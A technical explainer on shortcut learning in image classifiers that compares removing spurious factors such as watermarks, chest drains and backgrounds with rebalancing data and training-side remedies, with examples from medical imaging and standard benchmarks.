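# Removing shortcut factors from training images: how it works, why it is hard to do completely, and how it compares with other remedies for spurious correlation

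## What a shortcut factor is and what it means to remove one

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "horse" or "collapsed lung", to a picture. It learns from images that people have already labelled, and it can come to rely on any property that correlates with the label, including properties that have nothing to do with horses or lungs. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One remedy is to edit the unrelated property out of the images before training. Other remedies leave the property in the images and change the mix of the data or the training procedure.

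A well-documented case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that research groups used to compare their classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues took two classifiers with excellent test scores and traced which pixels drove their decisions. One of them, a model of an older type than today's neural networks, often based its "horse" decisions on a small source tag in a corner of the picture. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the model's score for "horse" dropped markedly. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tags were an accident of how the images were collected. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic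 crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark, and neither organisers nor contestants noticed for many years.

The other classifier, a deep neural network trained on the same photographs, did not use the tag. It relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its decisions. But it used a different shortcut for "aeroplane", relying partly on the plain blue padding at the image borders, which was there only because the network requires square images.

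### Spurious correlations, shortcut factors and core features

The tag was in the data for both classifiers, but only one used it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, builds its definitions on that difference. Every task has some features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation in the data between the label and any other feature is a *spurious correlation*, however strong it is. A *shortcut* exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

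A *shortcut factor* is a property of an image that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier is not meant to use. A *core feature* is a property that the classifier is meant to use, such as the horse. A spurious correlation may not hold in other data, and a classifier that relies on it may then fail. The literature has other names for this problem. "Clever Hans" behaviour is named after a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading its questioners' faces. "Confounder" is also used, but in the study of causation it means a common cause of two things, and Steinmann and colleagues advise keeping it for that meaning.

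Whether a factor is a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to learn. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in about 4% of them. The most common objection to a correlation, raised in 44% of the papers, was that it would not carry over to new data; 36% objected that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could raise more than one objection.) Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and usually reflects what the developer wants. For example, in the bird pictures used throughout this literature, the lake behind a bird is a shortcut factor if the aim is to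 tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but if the aim is to sort pictures by habitat, the lake is the core feature and the bird is the shortcut.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, identify shortcut factors by asking whether a feature is part of the object. Fingers, for example, often appear in pictures of sticking plasters but are not part of a plaster. They had first asked paid online workers whether the feature could be deleted without changing the right label, but the workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Their formal definition, which they call incomplete, is that a shortcut factor adds no information about the label once the core features are known.

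The same approach, with the second wording, later covered all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class, workers looked at five features that mattered to a trained network. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that they judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, including all five features in 15 classes.

### Correlations in the world and correlations from data collection

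Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, and cows stand on grass. Steinmann and colleagues call these correlations world-induced. They use "sampling-induced" for correlations that arise because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world, as when every waterbird picture happens to come from a photographer who signs the prints.

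The horse tag is a shortcut created by the way the images were collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, from radiology. A pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

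Removal is best suited to correlations that come from how the images were collected. Such a correlation has no cause outside the data collection, so a classifier loses nothing of lasting use without it. The shortcut is also usually a tag or token that covers a few pixels well away from the object. There is more reason to keep a correlation that exists in the world. Water behind a bird is real evidence that it is a waterbird, and remains so wherever the classifier is used. Whether to remove that correlation depends on how much the exceptions matter, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

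Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so drains and the diagnosis occur together in hospitals generally and not just in one dataset. But patients with a drain are already being treated, and it is most important to detect the condition in patients without one. There is therefore a strong case for removing the drain from training images, even though its link to the diagnosis exists in the world. Whether a correlation comes from the world or from the dataset is only a presumptive guide to whether the factor should be removed.

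Whether a factor can be removed also depends partly on how far it spreads through the image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) separates localised shortcuts, such as drains, from diffuse ones, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. An editor can draw a *mask*, a map of which pixels belong to the drain, but scanner noise has no outline. Many of the factors in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a collection of 124 spurious correlations that mislead large vision-language models, also lack an outline. Some involve a separate object, such as ski poles held by someone who is only walking, but others involve the setting, or the texture and material of the subject itself.

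### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

Standard training adjusts a model f so as to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. In symbols, it minimises

L_avg = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where x is an image, y its label, ℓ a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, and E the average over the training set. The formula has no term for how the model reaches its answer. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, draw the consequence: if a shortcut factor goes closely with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature, the model will favour it.

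Suppose there are 1,000 images of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds, and 95% of each show the bird on its usual background. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the images correctly. A rule that uses only the bird is right 92% of the time on either background, because the birds are hard to tell apart.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 100% | 92% |
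| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0% | 92% |
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 100% | 92% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0% | 92% |
| All images | 2,000 | 95% | 92% |

Judged by average error, the background rule wins. Yet it is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Each row above the last is a *group*: the images that share one label and one value of the shortcut factor. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, here 0% for the background rule and 92% for the bird rule. The matching quantity for training is the worst-group loss,

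L_wg = max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g],

which takes the average penalty within each group and keeps the largest.

The 95% comes from a real benchmark, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto oceans and lakes or onto forests, in those proportions. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After one pass through the data, a standard network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, which is close to what the background rule would score. When training continued until the network classified every training image correctly, its scores on new images rose to 97.3% and 60.0%. The network had therefore learned something about birds, but the gap in the worst group between 100% in training and 60% in the test fits Steinmann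 and colleagues' point that large networks can memorise the few exceptions instead of learning the core feature from them.

The averages here use the training proportions as weights. The Waterbirds test set puts half of each class on each background, so the background rule's unweighted accuracy there would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all do well on new images of the same kind. A simple network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers varied them.

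Noise matters as well as ease of learning. Steinmann and colleagues add that models tend towards the shortcut when the core features are noisier than the shortcut factor, for example when the bird is half hidden and the lake is clearly visible. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network whose true task is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a simpler feature also correlates with the label. Under the standard training algorithm, the simple feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be, the simple feature always comes to dominate. The proof covers only this small model, but it suggests that a shortcut can hold back the learning of the core feature as well as provide an alternative to it.

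### What ideal removal asks for

Write an image as x = (c, s, u), where c stands for the core features, s for the shortcut factor and u for everything else in the picture. The label is y. Removal is an editing function R that turns each training image x into a cleaned image R(x). Ideally it meets two demands:

- nobody can infer s from R(x);
- everything about c that one could read from x, one can still read from R(x).

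Taken literally, the demands conflict. In Waterbirds, bird type and background are correlated, so even if a waterbird is cut out perfectly and placed on plain grey, anyone who guesses that it came from a water picture will be right 95% of the time. The first demand therefore has to mean that R(x) gives no information about s *beyond* what c already gives, so that P(s | R(x), c) = P(s | c). If backgrounds are random within each class, a simple check is to train a second classifier on the cleaned waterbirds alone to tell those that stood on water from those that stood on land. The check is whether it does better than always guessing the more common background.

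Real edits can fail on either demand. The usual tools cover the masked region with a flat patch or use *inpainting*, which fills it with plausible pixels from an algorithm or generative model. Traces left by the edit are called *residue*. If only the tagged horse pictures end up with a blurred corner, the blur predicts "horse" exactly as well as the tag did. A duck cut out of a lake has no visible legs, and its flat lower edge still indicates water. The second demand fails when removing the shortcut also damages c. For example, a drain may lie across the edge of the lung that a radiologist needs to see, so painting out the drain covers part of c. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) lists this corruption of core features among the known reasons accuracy can drop after removal.

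### How medical studies measure the damage

Medical papers rarely report plain accuracy, because most images in a collection do not show the disease and a detector that always answers "healthy" would score well. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased images that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy images that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold for flagging an image. The *AUC*, which does not depend on that threshold, is the chance that the detector gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

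All three can hide poor performance on one group, just as average accuracy can. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a pneumothorax detector on a large public set of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes saw that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80% had one, so a detector that only looked for drains would reach 80% sensitivity while missing every untreated patient. The real detector was less extreme, but it also did better on cases with drains. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeats the comparison with a classifier trained on another collection, CheXpert, and reports AUCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

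Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in a more recent model, MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays and medical text together. On the first of those collections, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the drain group includes 10,494 images without pneumothorax and 1,692 with it, and the presence of a drain cannot separate the two within that group. The drain labels for the images without pneumothorax also came from an automatic labeller, and when the researchers checked five of these images by eye, three had a drain that the labeller had missed.

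There are three approaches to dealing with such factors. *Removal* means editing the training images until the shortcut factor can no longer be read from them. *Decorrelation* means keeping the factor in the data but making it equally common in every class, so that it stops predicting the label. *Training-side remedies* leave the images as they are and change the loss, the weight of each sample or the model.

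## The case for cleaning the images before training

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any property that predicts the label, and the main argument for removal is that a model cannot learn to use a property that is no longer in the images. Steinmann and colleagues class editing among the remedies that act on the dataset, which remove the spurious correlation before a model can learn it, whether the correlation comes from the world or from data collection. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization*, describe their cleaning of chest X-rays as addressing bias "at the source".

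They preferred cleaning because when hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images (federated learning), nobody can list beforehand every way in which one hospital's X-rays differ from another's. Training a model to ignore a particular confounder requires someone to identify the confounder and record it for each image, but a fixed cleaning routine can run at every hospital without such records. The same paper cites a COVID-19 study in which training a model to ignore a confounder beat two common cleaning steps on held-out data, so the case for cleaning does not depend on it always producing the most accurate model.

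Cleaned images work with any model. Of the two classifiers trained on the PASCAL photographs, only one used the source tag, and nobody knew beforehand which it would be. Cutting the tag out of the photographs would have protected both, along with any later model trained on the same set. The developer can still train by minimising the average loss, without knowing which group each image belongs to. In principle, removal can work even when the correlation is perfect. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, a method that gives extra weight to waterbirds on land has no images to weight, but an editor can still cut out the water.

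An edited image is also much easier to check than what a trained network relies on. A radiologist can open an edited X-ray and see whether the drain is gone and the edge of the lung is intact. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a public collection of chest X-rays, used a simple algorithm to erase text from its images, and people then checked them by hand. The purpose was patient privacy, but the check would be the same for a shortcut. However, it only covers traces that people can see, and a network may pick up fainter ones.

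### From naming the factor to retraining the model

Before a shortcut factor can be removed, such as the chest drain in X-rays of a collapsed lung, someone has to identify it. A radiologist might suspect the drain, or a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the model's decision might be bright along the tube. Checking large collections requires some automation. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that gives developers statistics on a collection and suggests a subset of images for people to review. The paper names patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts.

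The editor then has to locate the factor in every image. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, but a simple rule may be enough if the factor has a distinctive colour or brightness. Srinivasan and Seemakurthy (2024), in *Autoencoder Based Approach for the Mitigation of Spurious Correlations*, dealt with a detector that mistook sunlit patches of ground for ears of wheat. They marked every pixel with a brightness between 170 and 255, the top third of the scale, then blurred, shrank and regrew the marked areas. *CIRCA* (2022), a COVID-19 diagnosis system, uses an even simpler rule, discarding the most extreme pixel values at both ends of the brightness range, which removes some white letters from X-rays. Brightness isn't enough to identify a drain, because ribs are bright too, so the editor needs a segmentation network, which learns from hand-drawn examples to decide whether each pixel belongs to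 the object.

The resulting mask often needs widening by a few pixels, because a thin rim of drain outside it would still show where the drain ran. The editor fills the masked region and trains the classifier on the filled images. The developer should report test results for each group separately and use a second classifier to check for residue. A separate test is needed to see whether the model ignores the factor when it returns, using images that still contain it, as in a study of coloured patches on skin photographs. The developer must also decide whether to clean new patients' images in the same way. Horry and colleagues do so, and claim good results on outside data only when those data go through the same processing.

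### What to put in the hole

A mask marks the region to edit but doesn't specify what should replace it. The common ways of filling that region differ in how much effort they take and in the traces they leave in the image.

| Fill | What goes into the masked region | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, grey or another single value | The hole keeps the shape of the factor |
| Noise | Random pixel values | The same, with an unnatural texture |
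| Average training image | The mean of all training images at that spot | A blurred patch that may not match its surroundings |
| Classical inpainting | Colours continued inwards from the edge by a fixed formula | Seams, and little texture in large holes |
| GAN inpainting | Output of a network trained to fool a second network that judges realism | Can invent structures |
| Diffusion inpainting | Output of a network that turns noise into an image step by step | Slow, and can also invent structures |

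A flat fill adds no false anatomy, but the hole it leaves still shows which images had a drain. One remedy is to cut holes of the same shapes in images that never had a drain. In skin photographs, an average image can replace everything around the lesion. Generative fills are meant to leave no visible hole. Steinmann and colleagues list examples of several kinds of fill. Teso and Kersting covered shortcuts with noise, Nauta and colleagues trained GANs to paint them out of medical images, and other researchers used diffusion models to erase marks that an attacker had planted in training data.

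For the wheat images, Srinivasan and Seemakurthy filled each hole by extending the surrounding image into it, using a classical method based on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This left small breaks wherever the brightness changed sharply, so they trained another network to smooth them. They cleaned the images only after training, when using the trained model, and merged the detections from the original and cleaned versions. At one confidence setting, adding the inpainted version raised average accuracy across growing regions from 0.580 to 0.582. Accuracy reached 0.599 only when they also merged detections from a second set of trained weights, so inpainting alone accounted for little of the gain.

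### Factors that have no outline

Some factors affect the whole image, so removing them means changing all of it. Cropping discards margins where hospitals print text. Converting to greyscale removes a colour cast. Downsampling, which stores the image with fewer pixels, removes fine scanner noise. Frequency filtering is more selective. It splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and deletes those of a chosen fineness. Steinmann and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found that classifiers can rely on particular frequencies. Wang and colleagues trained on images from which they had deleted frequencies important for randomly chosen classes.

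These edits need no mask, but they also affect core features. A lung nodule may be only a few pixels wide, so downsampling can erase it along with the noise. For this reason, Horry and colleagues enlarged the images in their lung-outlining step from 224 to 512 pixels a side.

They also used histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey values of every image over the same range. One of their two collections was visibly brighter and lower in contrast than the other, and equalisation removed the difference. They observe that most chest X-ray studies do no other cleaning, but a model trained on images cleaned only this way did not generalise to the second collection at all.

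### Cleaning COVID-19 chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic led many groups to try removal on real data. Their training sets often combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from some hospitals with X-rays of other people from elsewhere, so a model could use the hospital as a shortcut, as the pneumonia classifier had. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models with high accuracy on the sources in their training data did poorly on unseen sources. They explain that a network can pick up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. Printed labels can also reveal the source of an X-ray, and Horry and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did so with up to 99.98% accuracy.

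An obvious remedy is to keep only the lungs. *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* (2020) compares three versions of each image: the whole X-ray, a rectangle cropped around the lungs, and the lungs alone on a black background. Cropping removes text in the margins. Isolating the lungs also removes structures between and around them, such as the breastbone.

In *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022) cleaned a British collection of 18,133 X-rays from 7,629 patients and retrained the same network after each stage. On the raw images, its AUC was 0.72. Removing 1,201 images that showed the abdomen or a side view of the chest raised the AUC to 0.75. They then trained a separate model for each of the two kinds of frontal X-ray. In the standard view, the patient stands and the beam enters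 from the back. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed from the front while sitting or lying down, so the view correlates with how ill the patient is. With the views separated, the AUC was 0.81 for both. Finally, they equalised the images, segmented the lungs and cropped to them, which raised the AUC to 0.88 for the view from the front and 0.82 for the standard view.

These gains are weaker evidence for removal than they appear. The first two steps edited no pixels, and the last combined three changes, so the effect of deleting the text is unknown. The training and test images also came from the same collection. If text had been a useful shortcut, it would have predicted the label in both sets, and deleting it should have lowered the test score. The score rose instead, which suggests that the cleaned images were easier to learn from, with the lungs larger and always centred. The direct evidence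 about shortcuts is a few heatmaps, in which the strongest signal came from text in the corner before cleaning and from inside the lungs afterwards.

Tests across collections are more informative. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) tested networks with everything outside the lungs masked in both training and test images. Networks trained on COVIDx, a widely used public collection, did exactly as well on COVIDx as they had without masking. One of them found 80% of the COVID-19 cases in COVIDx but only 43% in a Spanish collection. The shortcut had therefore survived the masking, and the researchers attribute it to differences in contrast and noise inside the lung region. Networks trained on the Spanish collection became more consistent between the two collections but still missed more than 30% of the cases in COVIDx.

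*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports a somewhat more encouraging result. When images were segmented to show only the lungs, a model trained on one source reached an AUC of 0.9 for COVID-19 on another, but the paper concludes that a strong bias from the source remained.

Horry and colleagues found the same limit with lung nodules. They trained on 247 Japanese X-rays and tested on an American collection. Isolating the lungs by segmentation made the results worse. The model did well only after they also used a network to fade the ribs, which stood out more in one collection than in the other. With equalisation, segmentation, cropping and rib suppression together, it flagged 89% of the American images. But all of those images came from patients with lung cancer, so a model that flagged every image would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure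 how often the model would flag healthy people.

### Networks that find the shortcut themselves

All these procedures start from a factor that has already been named. Several other methods use a network to select which pixels to remove, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. The first came from self-supervised learning, where a network learns about images by solving a task that needs no human labels, such as working out how two patches of a photograph fit together. These tasks have shortcuts too, such as slight colour fringes from the camera lens, which can reveal where a patch came from. Before this method, researchers countered such shortcuts with hand-designed edits, such as converting images to greyscale, dropping colour channels or blurring the colours.

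Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, replaced these edits with a second network, the "lens". The lens receives each image first and passes an altered copy to the main network. The main network trains to solve the puzzle, while the lens trains to make it fail with as small a change as possible. The loss for the lens has two parts,

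L_lens = L_adv + λ·L_rec,

where L_adv falls as the main network does worse, L_rec grows with the difference between the altered image and the original, and λ sets the balance. Since large changes are expensive, the lens does best by erasing something small that the main network depends on heavily. The assumption is that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for such an opponent to remove. The main network also trains on unaltered images.

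Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary labelled data and split it in two. An attention network produces a map A, with values between 0 and 1, that marks where the shortcut is. A replacement network produces the new pixels R. From an original image I they build

I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I,

which uses the new pixels where A is near 1 and keeps the old ones where A is near 0. The classifier minimises its usual loss L_CE on the result. The lens minimises

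λ·max(ρ, mean(A)) − λ·ρ − L_CE,

so it gains when the classifier does badly. It can alter a share ρ of the image without penalty and pays for anything beyond that. The method thus assumes that the shortcut is small and local and that the core features are spread more widely. The researchers also had to feed the classifier unedited copies. Without them, the classifier stopped using the shortcut once it was gone, the lens then stopped removing it, and the cycle began again.

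They planted shortcuts in training images, some of them from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy on clean images, averaged over three runs:

| Training images | Shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
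| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovers most of the lost accuracy for dots and logos. It does much worse with the watermark, which covers the whole picture and so violates the assumption. Guessing between geese and pelicans would give 50% accuracy. The lens only recoloured the dots whose colour carried the information, which was enough to make them useless, but it painted background over the dots whose position mattered.

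The best value of ρ for the position dots was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covered, and much larger values made the lens damage the rest of the image. A developer who does not know what the shortcut is cannot use its size to choose ρ, and often has no clean images on which to tune it. Müller and colleagues had no shortcut-free test set when they applied the lens to real COVID-19 X-rays, so they could show only that the heatmaps moved from text in the corners towards the lungs.

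*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) needs no opponent network. It first trains a classifier normally and computes a heatmap for each training image. It then blacks out the pixels whose heatmap value is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, and trains the same classifier on the masked images for one more pass at a low learning rate. Because the pixels it relied on most are hidden, the classifier has to use other features that predict the label. Training for longer on the masked images made the classifier lose what it had learned before.

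The method uses no group labels, even to choose between versions of the model. The test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so a classifier can use a person's sex as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The best competing method without group labels had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%.

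The gain on Waterbirds was smaller, partly because the researchers first fixed errors in the dataset. Some backgrounds already contained birds, and some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds. After these fixes, a standard network's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues had reported. MaskTune raised it to 86.4%. A method that does use group labels, to minimise the worst-group loss, reached 89.3%.

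MaskTune hides whatever the classifier relied on, whether or not it was a shortcut. If a classifier already looks at the bird, MaskTune covers the bird and pushes the classifier towards the water. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept this because they want the model to use many features, some of which may be spurious, so that it can still work when one is missing. This is a weaker aim than removing the shortcuts. They also note that the method may fail when the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, such as the tint that some cameras add, because no mask can cover it.

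### Erasing pacemakers, drains and rulers

When the shortcut factor is a known object, a generative model can erase it without hand-drawn outlines. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) presents FastDiME, which removes pacemakers and chest drains from X-rays and rulers from skin photographs. The method needs a diffusion model trained on such images and a classifier that recognises the object, so the training images must be labelled for whether they contain it.

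The method adds noise to an X-ray up to a chosen level and then removes the noise in small steps. At each step it nudges the image in a direction that makes the classifier less sure that a pacemaker is present, while a second term keeps the image close to the original. The classifier works poorly on noisy images, so it needs a clean preview of where the process is heading. An earlier method, DiME, ran a whole new round of noise removal to get each preview. FastDiME computes it directly. If x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε the model's estimate of the noise in it and a_t the known share of the original signal left at that step, the preview is

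x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t)·ε) / √a_t.

For 1,000 face images, this cut the time from about 12 hours to 36 minutes, or 46 minutes with the masking step.

To confine the edit, FastDiME starts comparing the preview with the original halfway through the process. At each step from then on, it makes a mask of the pixels that differ most, keeps its changes inside the mask, and restores the original everywhere else. Like the lens of Müller and colleagues, this method relies on the assumption that the shortcut occupies a small area.

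Weng and colleagues built FastDiME chiefly to detect shortcut learning. They trained classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the object. They then flipped the object in test images, erasing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent, and measured how far the predicted probability of disease moved on average:

| Object and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
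|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The stronger the correlation in training, the more the prediction moved, as expected if the classifier had learned the shortcut. But flipping the pacemaker still moved predictions by 0.12 when the training set was balanced. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, which suggests that the edits themselves disturb the classifier somewhat.

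The researchers only suggest training on the edited images, and they warn that a generator can learn the same spurious correlation as a classifier and might then erase signs of disease along with the pacemaker. To reduce that risk, they trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use the disease to recognise the device.

A system built for a children's hospital shows how well erasure works on crowded images. For *PCXR-Copilot*, Li, Girten and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 X-rays of children in cardiac intensive care, with a median of 19 devices in each. They trained a segmentation network to find the devices, using outlines drawn by people. Its masks scored 77.8% on Dice, a measure of overlap where 100% is a perfect match. A second network, adapted from the inpainting model LaMa, filled the masked regions.

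The difference in brightness between devices and nearby tissue fell by 67%, from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels on a scale of 256. The rest of each image stayed as it was. Traces of the devices remained where the mask missed part of a thin wire, where devices overlapped, and near the strong edges at the centre of the chest. Li and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could still tell which children had devices, but it might be able to because a third of the contrast remained.

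The system uses the cleaned images to estimate fluid in the lungs from how white the lungs look, not to train a diagnostic classifier. Bright metal and plastic would inflate this estimate. The correlation between the estimate and the share of the lung covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049 with cleaning, though it was weak to begin with. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital can view the masks and the cleaned images beside the original, the kind of inspection that advocates of removal have in mind.

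### Removing backgrounds with segmentation models

Segmenting photographs has become easier because general-purpose models can now outline many kinds of objects without training for each task. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses such a model to separate the objects in a picture, so an existing classifier can label the object without its surroundings. The classifier needs no retraining. The paper reports substantial gains over earlier methods on all five of its benchmarks for misleading backgrounds and co-occurring objects, including Waterbirds. Because the masking happens when the classifier is used, the approach depends on a good mask for every new picture.

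*WS²* (2025), a study of waste sorting, trains a classifier to distinguish pictures taken before unwanted objects are removed from those taken after, and uses it to locate the objects. The lighting differed between the two sets, so a classifier trained on the full pictures learned the background instead and was useless for locating the objects. The researchers therefore masked the background before training. They also added a third class of background-only images, taken equally from the "before" and "after" pictures, so that the background could no longer help to tell the two apart.

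*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) replaces backgrounds instead of only deleting them. People mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred images, and a network trained on these examples separates object from background in the rest. The method then fills the gap each object leaves and combines objects with backgrounds from other images, so the same background can appear behind objects of different classes. This works even when no training image breaks the correlation.

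## The case for keeping the factor and breaking the correlation

Swapping backgrounds between classes keeps the lakes and forests in the images but makes them useless for telling waterbirds from landbirds. The case for decorrelation is that a model learns to ignore a factor by seeing it equally often in every class. If half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are in front of water, a classifier that relies on the water gets half its training images wrong, so ordinary training pushes it to rely on the bird instead. A model that never sees water in training isn't corrected for relying on it.

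Removing artefacts can also leave traces behind, so Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, propose adding artefacts such as rulers to more skin photographs instead of erasing them.

### How many images balance takes

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, describe a shortcut factor s by the inequality P(y | s) ≠ P(y): knowing the factor changes the probability of the label y. Decorrelation aims for equality,

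P(y | s) = P(y) for every value of s.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. The probability of a waterbird is 0.5 overall but 950/1,000 = 0.95 among the images with water. A developer can restore the equality by dropping images, adding images or changing backgrounds:

| Change | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Total |
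|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Drop 900 images from each common group | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Add 900 images to each rare group | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 3,800 |
| Switch the background of 450 images per class | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |

After any of these changes, the background rule is right 50% of the time and the bird rule is still right 92% of the time, so the bird rule now has the lower average error.

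Dropping images is the simplest method, but it discards 90% of the data in the example. Cutting all four groups of the real Waterbirds set to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of 4,795 training images. Oversampling keeps every image and repeats the rare ones, but each of the 50 rare images in the example would appear 19 times, and a large network can memorise them.

Dropping images can also hurt performance on the common cases. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for 20 kinds of object that usually appear with a particular companion, such as skis with a person. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every image containing the object above every image without it. Dropping the images that showed both the object and its companion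 raised average precision from 24.1% to 28.1% for objects without their companion, but lowered it from 64.8% to 60.1% for objects with their companion.

Balancing a dataset breaks the correlation only for the factor that the developer has balanced. Equal numbers of lakes and forests, for example, do not stop a photographer's signature from correlating with the class. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* proves that removal can lower accuracy even on balanced data, so balance does not settle whether removal would help.

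### Pasting objects onto random backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested decorrelation for backgrounds in detail. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, insects, fish and vehicles, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them.

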